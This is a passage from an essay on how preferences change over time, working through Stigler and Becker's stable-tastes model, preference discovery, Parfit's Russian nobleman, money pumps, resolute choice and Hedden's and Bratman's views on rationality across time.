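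Hedonists can also make their thesis immune to all evidence by insisting that whatever people choose must be what they expected to enjoy most. The thesis would then fit Batson's results, but it couldn't explain why the sympathetic students stayed, because it would fit equally well if they had all left.

As a testable claim, hedonism is still possible but has become unlikely. Its defenders must assume either that people feel guilty no matter what excuse they are given, or that a different hidden feeling explains each experiment, whereas Batson need only assume that some students wanted Elaine's shocks to stop. Much of hedonism's appeal was that one motive seemed enough to explain everything people do. Batson and Shaw point out that a single clear case of another motive removes this advantage. We can still think of selfish reasons for a mother to run to a child with a skinned knee, but we no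 longer have any reason to prefer them to unselfish ones.

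## The music lover: changed behaviour with unchanged tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that someone who rarely listens to music at 20 but goes to a concert every week at 40 may have the same tastes as ever and have only become better at listening. The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker meant that there is nothing to dispute, because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the phrase to mean that argument must stop once two people find that they like different things.

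If this account is right, someone who seems to change can still be one coherent agent. The listener's choices at 20 and at 40 come from the same utility function, so she has no separate earlier and later preferences to reconcile.

Stigler and Becker also had a practical reason for their view. "Her tastes changed" can account for any behaviour, so an economist who settles for it stops looking for an explanation. They wanted economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

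### Listening as a skill

In Stigler and Becker's model, people don't want the goods they buy, as in ordinary economic theory, but things they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill. One of these is music appreciation, which a listener produces from hours of listening and a trained ear. Stigler and Becker treat the trained ear as a kind of capital because past listening builds it up. They assume that more time and more skill both produce more appreciation, and that an extra hour produces more for a skilled listener than for a beginner.

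Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and spends t of them on music. If her skill is S, she produces S√t units of music appreciation, and her other activities give her √(10 − t) units of satisfaction. The square roots mean that each further hour adds less than the one before. Her utility is the sum of the two:

U = S√t + √(10 − t)

Listening a little more raises her utility at a rate of S/(2√t) and lowers it at a rate of 1/(2√(10 − t)). She does best when the two rates are equal, at t = 10S²/(S² + 1).

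| Skill (S) | Best listening time | Music appreciation | Other satisfaction | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 3 | 9 hours | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

She listens for longer as her skill grows, although she always values a unit of appreciation exactly as much as a unit of anything else. Only the time she needs to produce it changes. Her first unit takes an hour when S is 1, 15 minutes when S is 2, and less than 7 minutes when S is 3. Economists call this time a shadow price, because nobody charges it. She consumes more appreciation as its shadow price falls, just as she might eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper.

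The example ignores the value of listening as an investment. In the full model, an hour of music today also builds skill for later, and Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that added skill from today's cost. Suppose the beginner listens for six hours instead of five. Her utility this week falls only from 4.47 to 4.45. If the extra hour raises her skill next week from 2 to 2.1, her highest possible utility next week rises from 7.07 to 7.36. A beginner who looks ahead will therefore listen for more than five hours.

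This investment is worth less to people with fewer years left to enjoy it, so Stigler and Becker expect that some older people will let their skill decline and listen less. They explain old people's attachment to custom in a similar way. When a country changes permanently, the young usually adapt more than the old, who have spent decades learning skills that suit the old ways and have little time left to benefit from new ones. This explains the difference without assuming, as people tend to, that the young are more easily seduced by novelty.

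### Heroin with the sign reversed

Heroin users also tend to consume more as they gain experience. Stigler and Becker suppose that a user wants "euphoria", which he produces from heroin and his capacity for euphoria. Unlike the music lover's skill, which grows with past listening, this capacity shrinks with past euphoria. Each dose then produces less euphoria, so euphoria costs him more and he consumes less of it, though he may still take more heroin.

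Suppose a dose at first produces 4 units of euphoria, and he takes 3 doses a week to get 12 units. Later a dose produces only 2 units. If he settles for 8 units because each one now takes more heroin, he needs 4 doses. When a dose produces just 1 unit and he settles for 5, he needs 5 doses. His heroin use has grown even though his euphoria has fallen by more than half.

This happens because his demand for euphoria is inelastic, so he cuts back proportionally less than the cost rises. If he had settled for 4 units when the cost first doubled, he would have needed only 2 doses, and his use would have fallen. Stigler and Becker say that heroin use grows because users are insensitive to the price of euphoria, which reverses the usual explanation that addiction makes users insensitive to price. With music, hours of listening grow only if the listener responds strongly to the falling cost. A tax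 should therefore reduce addicts' consumption only a little if the good wears down their capacity to enjoy it, and much more if the good builds that capacity.

Stigler and Becker call heroin a harmful addiction, but they mean only that taking it uses up this capacity. They even say a user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped him from taking it.

Many economists found this hard to accept. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, reports that Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof saw addicts as caught between short-term and long-term interests, since some addicts agree to enter rehabilitation. Becker replied in 1992 that addicts may have made a reasonable gamble and lost, because they could not know how much more addicted the next dose would make them. This explains why someone might regret having started, but it explains less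 well why a man who knows exactly what the drug does to him resolves every morning to stop and buys more every evening.

### Skill or taste

In the listener's utility function, S stands for skill, but it could equally stand for how much she cares about music. If S is skill, a rise from 1 to 3 means that she hears more in the music while her tastes stay the same. If S is the importance she gives to music, the same rise means that she cares about it three times as much, though she hears no more in it than before. She listens for five, eight and then nine hours in either case, so we can't tell from her hours whether her taste has changed.

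The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in 1989. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he says that a change in music's power to relax the listener is not radically different from a change in her taste for music. The mathematics supports him. According to Jacobs, Frans Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which people form habits that change how much they enjoy things, and foresee this effect. One economist can therefore say that the listener's tastes are fixed and another that they change, without disagreeing about anything she does.

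Stigler and Becker's approach is a form of state-dependent utility, in which the value of an option depends on the person's circumstances, or "state". This idea is often harmless, as in Jacobs's example of someone who would give up more ice cream for winter boots in January than in July. Nobody would say her tastes had changed, because boots are more useful in the cold.

But a modeller can count almost anything as part of the state, including things nobody can observe. Marta preferred a flat at 25 and a village house at 60. We could say she always wanted "ease", which she produced from cafés when young and from a garden once she had built up enough "quiet capital". If she moved back to the city at 70, we could say her quiet capital had worn out. Jacobs points out that a modeller can fit stable preferences to any sequence of choices by making the preferences complicated enough. Joel Sobel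 similarly complained that modellers can freely choose the hidden goods, the amount of skill and how skill produces the goods.

Jacobs concludes that the model in its pure form is practically irrefutable. This seems right about "ease" but too strong for music, because researchers could measure skill separately. They could test whether the woman notices when a theme returns in a different key. If she listened for twice as long as before but her ear had not improved, that would count against the explanation from skill. They could also see whether she listens less after learning that she will soon lose her hearing. Someone who listens partly to build up skill for later should cut back, while someone who has simply come to love music has no such reason to.

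The evidence on whether people look ahead in this way is mixed. Jacobs describes Panos Pashardes's study of British spending, which found signs of foresight, and John Muellbauer's study of American spending, which found that people were shortsighted.

A model can predict behaviour perfectly without correctly describing the person's mind. If preferences are mental states that cause choices, a growing skill and a growing taste are different causes, and which one is at work is a question of fact. We have some reason to suspect that heroin changes what its users want. Wants depend on the brain, and it would be surprising if years of heroin use changed much else in the brain but left all fundamental preferences unchanged. Growing up also changes the brain a great deal. These facts don't show which preferences have changed, but they make it hard to believe that none ever do.

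### What the assumption is good for

Stigler and Becker knew they could not prove their thesis. They wrote that economists should choose between fixed and changing tastes by comparing how much each assumption helps them explain. In their view, assuming that tastes differ had not helped explain any significant behaviour, and such assumptions were "a convenient crutch" when an economist's analysis stalled. Explanations based on cost are at least constrained by the rule that people consume less of a thing when it becomes more expensive, whereas a taste can change in any direction.

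This is good advice about where to look first, but the rule restricts an explanation only if we can determine the cost independently of the choice we want to explain. If an economist infers the cost of "ease" from Marta's decision to move house, the rule excludes very few explanations.

Richard Bradley argues that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares a model that explains every change in preference by new information, one that also lets people's prior beliefs change, and a more general one that lets their fundamental desires change as well. An economist who uses the general model can still try to explain a change by information first, and so can allow for changes in taste without giving up the search for other explanations that Stigler and Becker wanted to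 encourage.

Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. If everyone has the same tastes, the difference must come from something in people's circumstances that the model doesn't specify.

### Sewing lessons by lottery

To test whether people's preferences stay the same when their circumstances change, researchers need a change those people did not choose. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) found one in New Delhi, which they describe in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a title borrowed from Stigler and Becker. Two charities there offered women from poor neighbourhoods a six-month course in stitching and tailoring, and assigned places by public lottery. The researchers had 121 applicants play two games before the lottery in 2010 and again in 2011, five months after the course ended. Of these, 82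 had won a place and 39 had not. The course raised monthly incomes by 150 per cent relative to those of the women who missed out.

In one game, each woman got 50 rupees and could invest any part of it, with an even chance of quadrupling or losing what she invested. In the other, she spent a minute filling small bags with beans. Beforehand, she chose between 4 rupees a bag and a competitive rate, which paid 16 rupees a bag if she filled at least as many as an opponent and nothing otherwise. She also guessed how many bags she would fill.

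On average, the women's willingness to take risks and to compete did not change significantly in either group, but they became less overconfident. In 2010 the average woman expected to fill 2.86 times as many bags as she did, and in 2011 this ratio fell to 2.15. Dasgupta and colleagues put this down to experience with the task, which seems right. The women's beliefs about themselves changed, and Stigler and Becker never denied that beliefs change.

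The results are weaker evidence for stable preferences than they appear. If the women who took the course had started taking more risks, a defender of fixed tastes could have attributed the change to their higher incomes, and no change would also have fitted fixed tastes. Only the other 39 women could have produced results that were hard to reconcile with fixed tastes, because their opportunities had supposedly stayed the same.

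The averages for these 39 women also don't show how many changed their choice. The mean and spread of the changes that Dasgupta and colleagues report imply that 14 women switched between the two rates of pay, eight in one direction and six in the other. This does not refute stable preferences, because a woman who finds the two rates about equally attractive might well choose differently on another day. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that, on three of their four measures, the women varied more from one another than from one year to the next. But more than a third of them made a different choice a year later, so the results do not strongly support the idea that tastes are stable.

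The experiment counts more clearly against the claim that tastes are the same for everyone. In 2010, 38 per cent of the women chose the competitive rate, and differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, schooling, caste, marriage and household income. One of their formal tests proves little, though, because it counted preferences as uniform only if more than 90 per cent of the women were within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average. The standard deviation measures how much the women differ, so this threshold shrinks as their differences do, and they would probably have failed the test even if they had differed by a single rupee. On a bell curve, only about 8 per cent of people are that close to the average.

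The published version, *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), again reports that preferences seem stable after accounting for the new income opportunities. But we can learn little about how someone comes to love music from attitudes to risk and competition over a year.

### Finding out what one liked all along

We can also explain changed behaviour with fixed tastes by supposing that people don't know their tastes yet. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through experience, an idea economists call the discovered preference hypothesis. James Mirrlees had earlier made a similar point about visiting the Taj Mahal. A person can't be sure how much she will like it until she is there, but she may still have a firm preference.

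Plott would say that the listener misjudged her own tastes at 20, because she would have loved string quartets if she had given them a chance. For Stigler and Becker, she was right to expect little enjoyment from a quartet at that age, since she had not yet learned to listen.

In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) examine why such mistakes can last. One of the three had avoided celeriac, expecting to dislike it, but then tried some and enjoyed it. In their model, a person learns exactly how much she likes a food from a single proper mouthful, but she has to give up something else to try it.

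Suppose bread is worth 5 to her. She thinks a mangosteen has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth 2, so she expects it to be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is 1.4 less than bread. If she loves it, she gains 5 each later time she can have one, and if not, she goes back to bread. Her expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1 per later occasion. She should try the mangosteen if she expects at least two more chances to eat one, but not if she expects only one.

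People may therefore never find out that they like something, especially if it is rare or expensive. In the model, this happens more often to people who are poor, impatient or cautious, or who have little time left. People also become too pessimistic about things they have not tried, because they are more likely to try something they overrate and discover their mistake than to try something they underrate. Delaney and colleagues add that people's choices eventually settle down even if they are wrong about some of their own tastes. Stable choices, like those in New Delhi, therefore don't prove that people know what they like.

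The researchers tested the model in an online experiment and confirmed nearly every prediction they could test, although participants made more errors than the model predicted. But they had assigned each participant a fixed value for every good and paid them accordingly. The experiment therefore shows how people search for a fixed value when there is one, but not that their own tastes are fixed.

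Evidence about people's own preferences is mixed. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that a common inconsistency in choices between gambles became rarer when people repeatedly saw the results of their choices, but not when they repeated the task without seeing the results. In other experiments that Jacobs reviews, people remained inconsistent even when the tasks were simple or they had time to reconsider. He adds that nobody can refute the hypothesis unless its defenders say how much experience is enough.

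Tastes that change with repeated exposure are poorly explained as the discovery of tastes people already had. If people only had to discover that they liked chili, one mouthful would be enough, but some take years to go from disliking it to liking it. In the formula experiment, chance determined which babies would come to accept the bitter flavour, so it is hard to believe that the bottles only revealed a liking they already had. Discovery also can't explain why people tire of a song they loved after hearing it a hundred times. A defender could say that the listener always had a hidden taste for quartets heard with a trained ear, but then her training would explain most of the change, as Stigler and Becker said.

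### Reasons that start and stop mattering

In *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List object that the standard model of rational choice can't account for preference changes that come from experience or psychological shifts instead of new information. They describe each option by its properties, only some of which move a person at any given time. When different properties start to move her, her preferences can change. In a later version of the model, she also has a ranking of sets of properties, which represents how she weighs reasons and stays fixed when her preferences change.

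Suppose the listener can hear a string quartet, which is intricate, go to a dance band, which is danceable, or watch television, which is neither. She always ranks intricate music above danceable music, and either above nothing. Her preferences then depend only on which of the two properties move her:

| What moves her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Only whether she can dance to it | Dance band ≻ quartet ∼ television |
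| Both properties | Quartet ≻ dance band ≻ television |
| Only whether it is intricate | Quartet ≻ dance band ∼ television |
| Neither property | Quartet ∼ dance band ∼ television |

At 20 she cares only about dancing, so she prefers the band. At 40 intricacy matters to her too, and she prefers the quartet. She need not have learned any new facts about either, since she may already have known at 20 that quartets are intricate.

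A modeller could invent reasons as freely as hidden skills, but the model makes predictions that link different choices. For example, if the listener no longer cares about dancing, she should also be indifferent between two records that differ only in how danceable they are.

The model has trouble with someone who comes to weigh the same reasons differently. If the listener ranks danceable music above intricate music, and both properties matter to her throughout her life, she will always prefer the band. In the model, she can come to prefer the quartet only if dancing stops mattering to her altogether, yet plenty of people still love dancing and have come to love quartets more. The model also can't explain how a property that puts someone off comes to attract her. If she ranks a harsh sound below no sound at all, she can stop minding harshness, but she can't start to seek it out. The modeller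 would have to add another property, such as excitement, that begins to matter to her.

The model also doesn't explain why a property starts to matter, and its fixed ranking of reasons looks a lot like a fundamental preference. In effect, Dietrich and List let the listener's preference between a quartet and a band change but keep a deeper preference fixed, much as Stigler and Becker do.

### One utility function for a whole life

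The three approaches differ over a retired violinist who hears as much in a quartet as she ever did but no longer cares to listen. Stigler and Becker would predict that she goes on listening, unless something else has become more attractive or her time more valuable, because her skill is intact. The discovery account doesn't fit her either, because after fifty years of playing she can't still be discovering her true taste. Dietrich and List can describe her easily, since intricacy has stopped moving her. They can also describe the woman who lost her taste for company when she learned of a death. A skill at enjoying company would be unlikely to vanish so suddenly. But their model is less natural for the beginner whose listening grows by a few minutes every month, because a reason in it either moves her or does not. Stigler and Becker's model suits her much better. It therefore seems unlikely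 that any one of the three explains every change.

Fixed tastes would also not be enough to make a person coherent over time. We can write a single utility function for Marta's whole life that values the flat more at 25 and the house more at 60. At 25 she could still act only on the values for that age and sell her grandmother's house. Stigler and Becker's listener avoids this mistake because she practises for the sake of the appreciation she will enjoy in later years. They even say that assuming stable preferences consistently rules out caring less about a benefit because it comes later. But people often do, like the woman who wanted one apple today instead of two tomorrow.

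So the listener's coherence depends on both her fixed tastes and her concern for her future. That concern comes easily to her, because at 20 she already wants the music appreciation she will have more of at 40. Marta at 25 has less reason to plan for the house, since she does not yet want what it offers. The choice to become a parent makes it much harder to say how much weight she should give to the wishes of her later self.

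## The young nobleman who expects to lose his ideals

At 25, Marta may have had no idea that she would one day want her grandmother's house. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a young man who knows how he is likely to change and tries to stop his later self from acting on that change. Parfit returned to the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man she is married to as only his "corrupted later self".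 In middle age he does lose them. He asks her to consent to revoking the document and says he releases her from her promise.

A person who has received a promise can usually cancel it, unless something clouds his judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him. The middle-aged Russian is calm and sane, but Parfit thinks the Russian's wife may still refuse to let him cancel her promise. She may believe she made it to the young man she married, who has in a sense ceased to exist. Her promise would then be like one made to someone who has died, which nobody can cancel.

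Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's land. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the young man she married has in effect died, she is a widow, but the document requires a wife's consent.

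Beck's point about the land is the most serious. The young Russian does not yet own the estates, whereas a mother who leaves her house to a charity, without asking the son who hoped for it, is giving away her own property. This difference matters even if his document works by law and not by promise. If the younger and older man are separate selves, the wife has a reason to refuse, but the older man can also complain that a stranger gave away his property. We can ask whether anyone in the story is irrational without deciding how many selves it contains.

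### Who is irrational, and when

Suppose the Russian signs the document at 25 and at 50 asks his wife to revoke it. His preferences are give ≻₂₅ keep and keep ≻₅₀ give. Like Marta's preferences about the flat and the house, they meet every condition for coherence at a single time.

Someone might still accuse the young man of imprudence. On a common view of self-interest, a rational person gives equal weight to all his present and future desires, so the young man should count his later wish to keep the land as heavily as his present wish to give it away. Parfit argues that this can't be right for desires that rest on ideals. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. To weigh these equally, he would have to treat his ideals as mere tastes, giving what he thinks worthless the same weight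 as what he thinks justified.

If the young man believed that he would become conservative by growing wiser and better informed about what matters, he would in effect have changed his mind already. So he must expect the change to be a corruption, or at least no improvement.

A sceptic can ask why the young nobleman is so sure that his present ideals are right. Parfit admits that this confidence may be arrogant. But he points out that if the nobleman should give weight to conservative values because he might be wrong, he should give the same weight to the values of every conservative who is as likely to be right as he is, and no special weight to those of his own later self.

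This seems right about which values are sound. But the older man will also have to live without the estates, which gives the young man a reason to consider his wishes that doesn't apply to a conservative neighbour's. It is hard to say how much weight the older man's wishes should get. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed assigning weights to a person's different selves, an idea that matters more in the choice to become a parent.

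The older man isn't irrational either, since he no longer believes in the reason for giving the land away. If he had merely learned a new fact, for instance that moneylenders would seize the land from the peasants within a year, only a derived preference would have changed, and the young man would also have wanted to keep the land if he had known. His wife could then consent without betraying anyone. She has a dilemma only if a fundamental preference has changed.

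### Paying twice to end up with the same thing

The money pump that cost the stamp collector 30 cents also seems to work against someone whose preferences change. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody 2019) gives the example of someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back.

Suppose a woman has a ticket for a ski trip but prefers a beach trip. She pays $1 to swap tickets. Before either trip takes place, she comes to prefer skiing and pays $1 to swap back. She ends up with her original ticket and $2 less than she started with.

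- When she first swaps, B − 1 ≻ A.
- When she swaps back, A − 2 ≻ B − 1.

Each choice fits the preferences she has when she makes it. Yet she prefers A to A − 2 at both times, so she ends up with something worse than if she had done nothing.

The loss depends on the assumption that a ticket is worth nothing to her until the trip. Suppose A and B are paintings instead, and she hangs B on her wall for a year. If she gets 5 more from looking at it than she would have got from A, she has paid 2 for something worth 5. She loses the full 2 only if having B in the meantime was worth no more to her than having A, and she loses overall only if the difference was less than 2. Similarly, nobody thinks a couple foolish for moving to a larger home when their children are born and a smaller one when the children leave, even though they pay estate agents for both moves.

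The woman can avoid the loss if she foresees that she will swap the tickets back. Her choice is then between A and A − 2, so she should keep A. If she is unsure, she has to weigh the risk. Suppose the beach trip is now worth 4 more to her than the ski trip, and this is her only chance to get it. She gains 4 − 1 = 3 if her preference lasts and loses 2 if it doesn't. If the probability that it changes is p, her expected gain is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p, so she should swap if p is below 0.6. If p is 0.4 and her preference does change, she loses 2, but the swap was still a reasonable bet.

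We tend to judge her more harshly than other people who lose reasonable bets. Doody describes a game show in which a contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home. She puts the voucher in the box with a beach holiday, suddenly feels like skiing, and takes the box with a ski holiday instead. Her loss of the voucher looks irrational. In a second show, a die determines which box contains the holiday she prefers. She puts the voucher in the box more likely to contain it, learns that the holiday is in the other box, and takes that one, so losing the voucher looks like bad luck.

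Doody explains this by proposing that people have a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. The contestant who wanted to ski could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday, while the one who was unlucky with the die could not have hidden her loss. Doody doesn't test this guess about psychology. But if something like it is right, our sense that the woman has been foolish is poor evidence that she has been irrational.

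### Why circular preferences are worse

The woman with the tickets always has a favourite, but the stamp collector had circular preferences that never changed. If the collector had been told to choose one of the three stamps, she would have preferred another to whichever she took.

Foresight is also less help to someone with circular preferences. Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, describes a version of the pump in which the victim starts with one of each item. The dealer offers her each of the three swaps whether or not she accepts the others, a refinement Hedden takes from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. She would rather accept each swap than refuse it, so she pays all three fees and ends up with the same three items, even if she foresaw this.

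### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz described three types of people whose plans later stop appealing to them (summarised in *Who Are I*, He and Zhou 2021). A "spendthrift" doesn't notice the problem and always does what looks best at the moment. A "precommitter" chooses a plan and binds herself to it. A "thrift" can't bind herself, so she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

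Theorists now call the spendthrift naive and the thrifty person sophisticated. Peter Hammond analysed both kinds of choice in 1976, and in 1990 Edward McClennen defended another kind, called resolute choice. A resolute person carries out her plan because she made it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer to do something else.

Suppose the young Russian can't find a lawyer to draw up his document. He can accept the inheritance or let it pass to a cousin who can be relied on to give half the land to the peasants.

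- If he is naive, he accepts the inheritance, because he plans to give away all the land. At 50 he keeps it, and the peasants get nothing.
- If he is sophisticated, he knows that his plan would come to nothing, so he lets the cousin inherit, and the peasants get half.
- If he is resolute, he accepts the inheritance and gives all the land away at 50, although he would by then prefer to keep it.

Resolute choice has the best result by the young man's standards. Its defenders argue on practical grounds that resolute people can carry out good plans without paying for lawyers or settling for half. This is persuasive when a person's wants stay much the same. But at 50 the Russian no longer cares about the result his resolve would achieve, and he would be giving up his estates for ideals he now thinks were mistaken.

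Resolve is more useful when both selves can gain from it. In Hedden's version of Parfit's Russian example, a nobleman will receive $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he did both, the gifts would cancel each other out.

| What he does | Ranking at 20 | Ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1st | 4th |
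| Gives nothing | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives only to the right | 4th | 1st |

At 20 he does better by giving to the left, and at 60 by giving to the right, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives everything away to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have given nothing. Foresight helped the woman with the tickets, but it doesn't help him, because his later gift doesn't depend on the earlier one. Hedden compares the nobleman's younger and older selves to the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

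If the nobleman could trust himself to keep to a plan, he could settle on giving nothing. At 60 he would have some reason to keep to it, since his younger self held back because of the plan. But that restraint would already be in the past, and he would get what he most wants by taking advantage of it. Defenders and critics of resolute choice disagree about whether he should.

### When only the reward has come closer

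People also abandon plans without any change in what they value. The woman who reversed her choice between one apple and two did so because of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often write as

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and k measures how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose k is 0.2 and someone can have 100 on one day or 110 on the day after. The table shows how much each reward is worth to her as the two days get closer.

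| Days until the 100 | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 83.33 | 78.57 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

A month ahead she prefers to wait for the 110. Five days ahead she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the 100. The formula and the value of k stay the same, and only D changes.

We can tell her apart from the Russian by asking each of them about something further away. If we offered her 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 on the day she takes the 100, she would again choose to wait for the 110. If we asked the Russian at 50 about a second estate that he will inherit in twenty years, he would want to keep that too, because his reversal doesn't depend on how near the land is.

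This difference affects whether binding oneself is fair to the later self. The woman prefers the larger sum for most of the month, and would prefer it again in any similar choice far enough ahead. If she arranges in advance to receive the 110, she overrules a preference that lasts a few days. Odysseus was presumably glad of the ropes once his ship had passed the Sirens, but the Russian, if his new values last, will never be glad that his younger self bound him.

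A dealer can also exploit her. Suppose she has a claim to 100 in 30 days. She will pay up to 0.99 today to exchange it for 110 in 31 days, so the dealer charges 0.50. On day 30 she will pay up to 8.33 to reverse the exchange, so he charges 8. She ends up with her original 100 but has paid 8.50 in fees. As with the tickets, she could prevent this by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first.

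But foresight can also make someone like her worse off. He and Zhou cite a 1999 result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who showed that people with such foresight sometimes take an immediate reward too early. For example, suppose a man can go to the cinema on one of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order, and he counts any pleasure later than today at half its value.

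If he is naive, he expects to hold out for the best film, which is worth 6.5 to him in advance. He skips the 3 and the 5, but on the third Saturday he prefers the 8 to waiting. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore be worth only 4, so he would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth only 2.5, so he takes the 3. Because he correctly predicts his impatience, he sees the worst film. He would see the 13 if he could bind himself in advance, so people who understand their own impatience may pay for a way to do that.

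### Hedden on reason at a single moment

This leaves open whether the nobleman who gave to both sides was irrational or only unfortunate. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the requirements of rationality apply to a person only at each moment. What you should think now doesn't depend directly on what you thought yesterday, and your beliefs about your own past and future views count for no more than your beliefs about other people's views.

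Hedden makes this argument about beliefs. He imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything. Frank seems irrational, while a conference full of physicists who disagree seems fine. According to Hedden, this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day. The same evidence can't support each of his views, so at some point he must hold one it doesn't support. We don't need a rule against changing his mind to explain why he seems irrational.

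Hedden supports this with a puzzle about identity. A machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. But we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she should believe without settling that dispute. He concludes that what a person should believe doesn't depend on who she used to be.

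He also thinks that being rational means doing what is sensible from your present point of view. Doody illustrates why with the advice "Follow the plans you made yesterday", which is no use to someone who has forgotten them. She can act on "Follow the plans you now think you made yesterday", but that advice depends on her present state of mind.

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* Hedden applies a similar view to action. He argues that only the decisions a person can make at the time can be rational or irrational, not a series of actions spread over forty years. If the nobleman believed at 20 he could settle what he would do at 60, he should have decided to give to the left and never to the right. If he believed he had no such control, giving to the left was the best he could do. At 60 he again made the best decision available. So he may have wasted $100,000 without making an irrational decision.

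The best objection to Hedden's view of preferences is that nothing keeps them stable the way evidence keeps beliefs stable. He can criticise Frank because the evidence supports some theories better than others. But two people who know all the same facts can reasonably want different things, so one person could want different things on different days without being wrong on any of them. Imagine a student who prefers biology on Monday, law on Tuesday and history on Wednesday, and changes her course each time. A reviewer of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* points out that finishing a degree takes time and a stable commitment to a subject. The student will never finish one, however much she wants to, and Hedden's view seems to leave us unable to say what she has done wrong.

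Hedden has a partial answer. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a professor who is invited to write an article. Ideally, she should accept and write it, but she knows that if she accepted, she would never start. Hedden thinks she should decline, though he allows that we might still criticise her for lacking the ability to control what she does later. We could criticise the student in the same way. But this is the ability to keep to a decision over time, and if reason requires someone to have it, it is hard to see why reason never requires them to use it.

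Podgorski (2016) makes a related objection in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, arguing that there can be rational rules for mental processes, which take time. Someone working through a proof, for example, has to get from one step to the next. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that he finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing, but that there may be requirements on reasoning as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a moment. This would let him criticise some bad reasoning, but it doesn't obviously help with the student, who may reason well every morning.

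### Bratman on keeping to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that rationality does place requirements on people across time. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, so they make plans. A plan is useless if they reconsider it every hour. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he argues that rationality requires planners to make consistent plans, find means to their ends, and keep their plans fairly stable.

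The usefulness of planning explains why it is good to be a planner in general, but not why someone should stick to a particular plan when dropping it would do no harm. Bratman therefore adds that these rules reflect what it takes for a person to govern her own life, both at a moment and over time, and that we deeply want to govern our lives over time. He distinguishes this from merely managing oneself. Odysseus manages himself by having his crew tie him to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing, because the ropes hold him in place. By this standard the Russian's document is also a way of managing himself, since it takes the decision away from him.

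Hedden and Bratman disagree most clearly about people whose values don't change. Hedden describes someone who can't rank a scuba holiday against a safari, even when $50 is added to either one. She puts $50 in the box with the scuba ticket, then takes the box with the safari ticket. She could have had the safari and the $50. Neither choice went against her preferences, so on Hedden's view she did nothing irrational. Bratman can say that once she had settled on scuba, she should have kept to it unless something gave her a reason to reconsider.

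His critics ask why an earlier decision should matter once a person does reconsider it. Suppose a driver has chosen one of two equally good roads to San Francisco and then thinks about the choice afresh. It would be odd for her to count "I chose the coast road this morning" among the advantages of the coast road. She has a reason not to reopen the question, because thinking about it again wastes effort, but Hedden can accept that reason, since it concerns whether to deliberate again rather than which road to take.

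In *On self-governance over time* (2021), Sergio Tenenbaum criticizes the same weak point. He grants that self-governance can explain why a person's plans should fit together at one time, but doubts that it can explain why they should fit together across time. Someone with conflicting intentions now can't act on all of them, so it is unclear what she stands for. But someone whose intentions have changed since last year may be clear about what she stands for now, and may govern herself well by acting on it.

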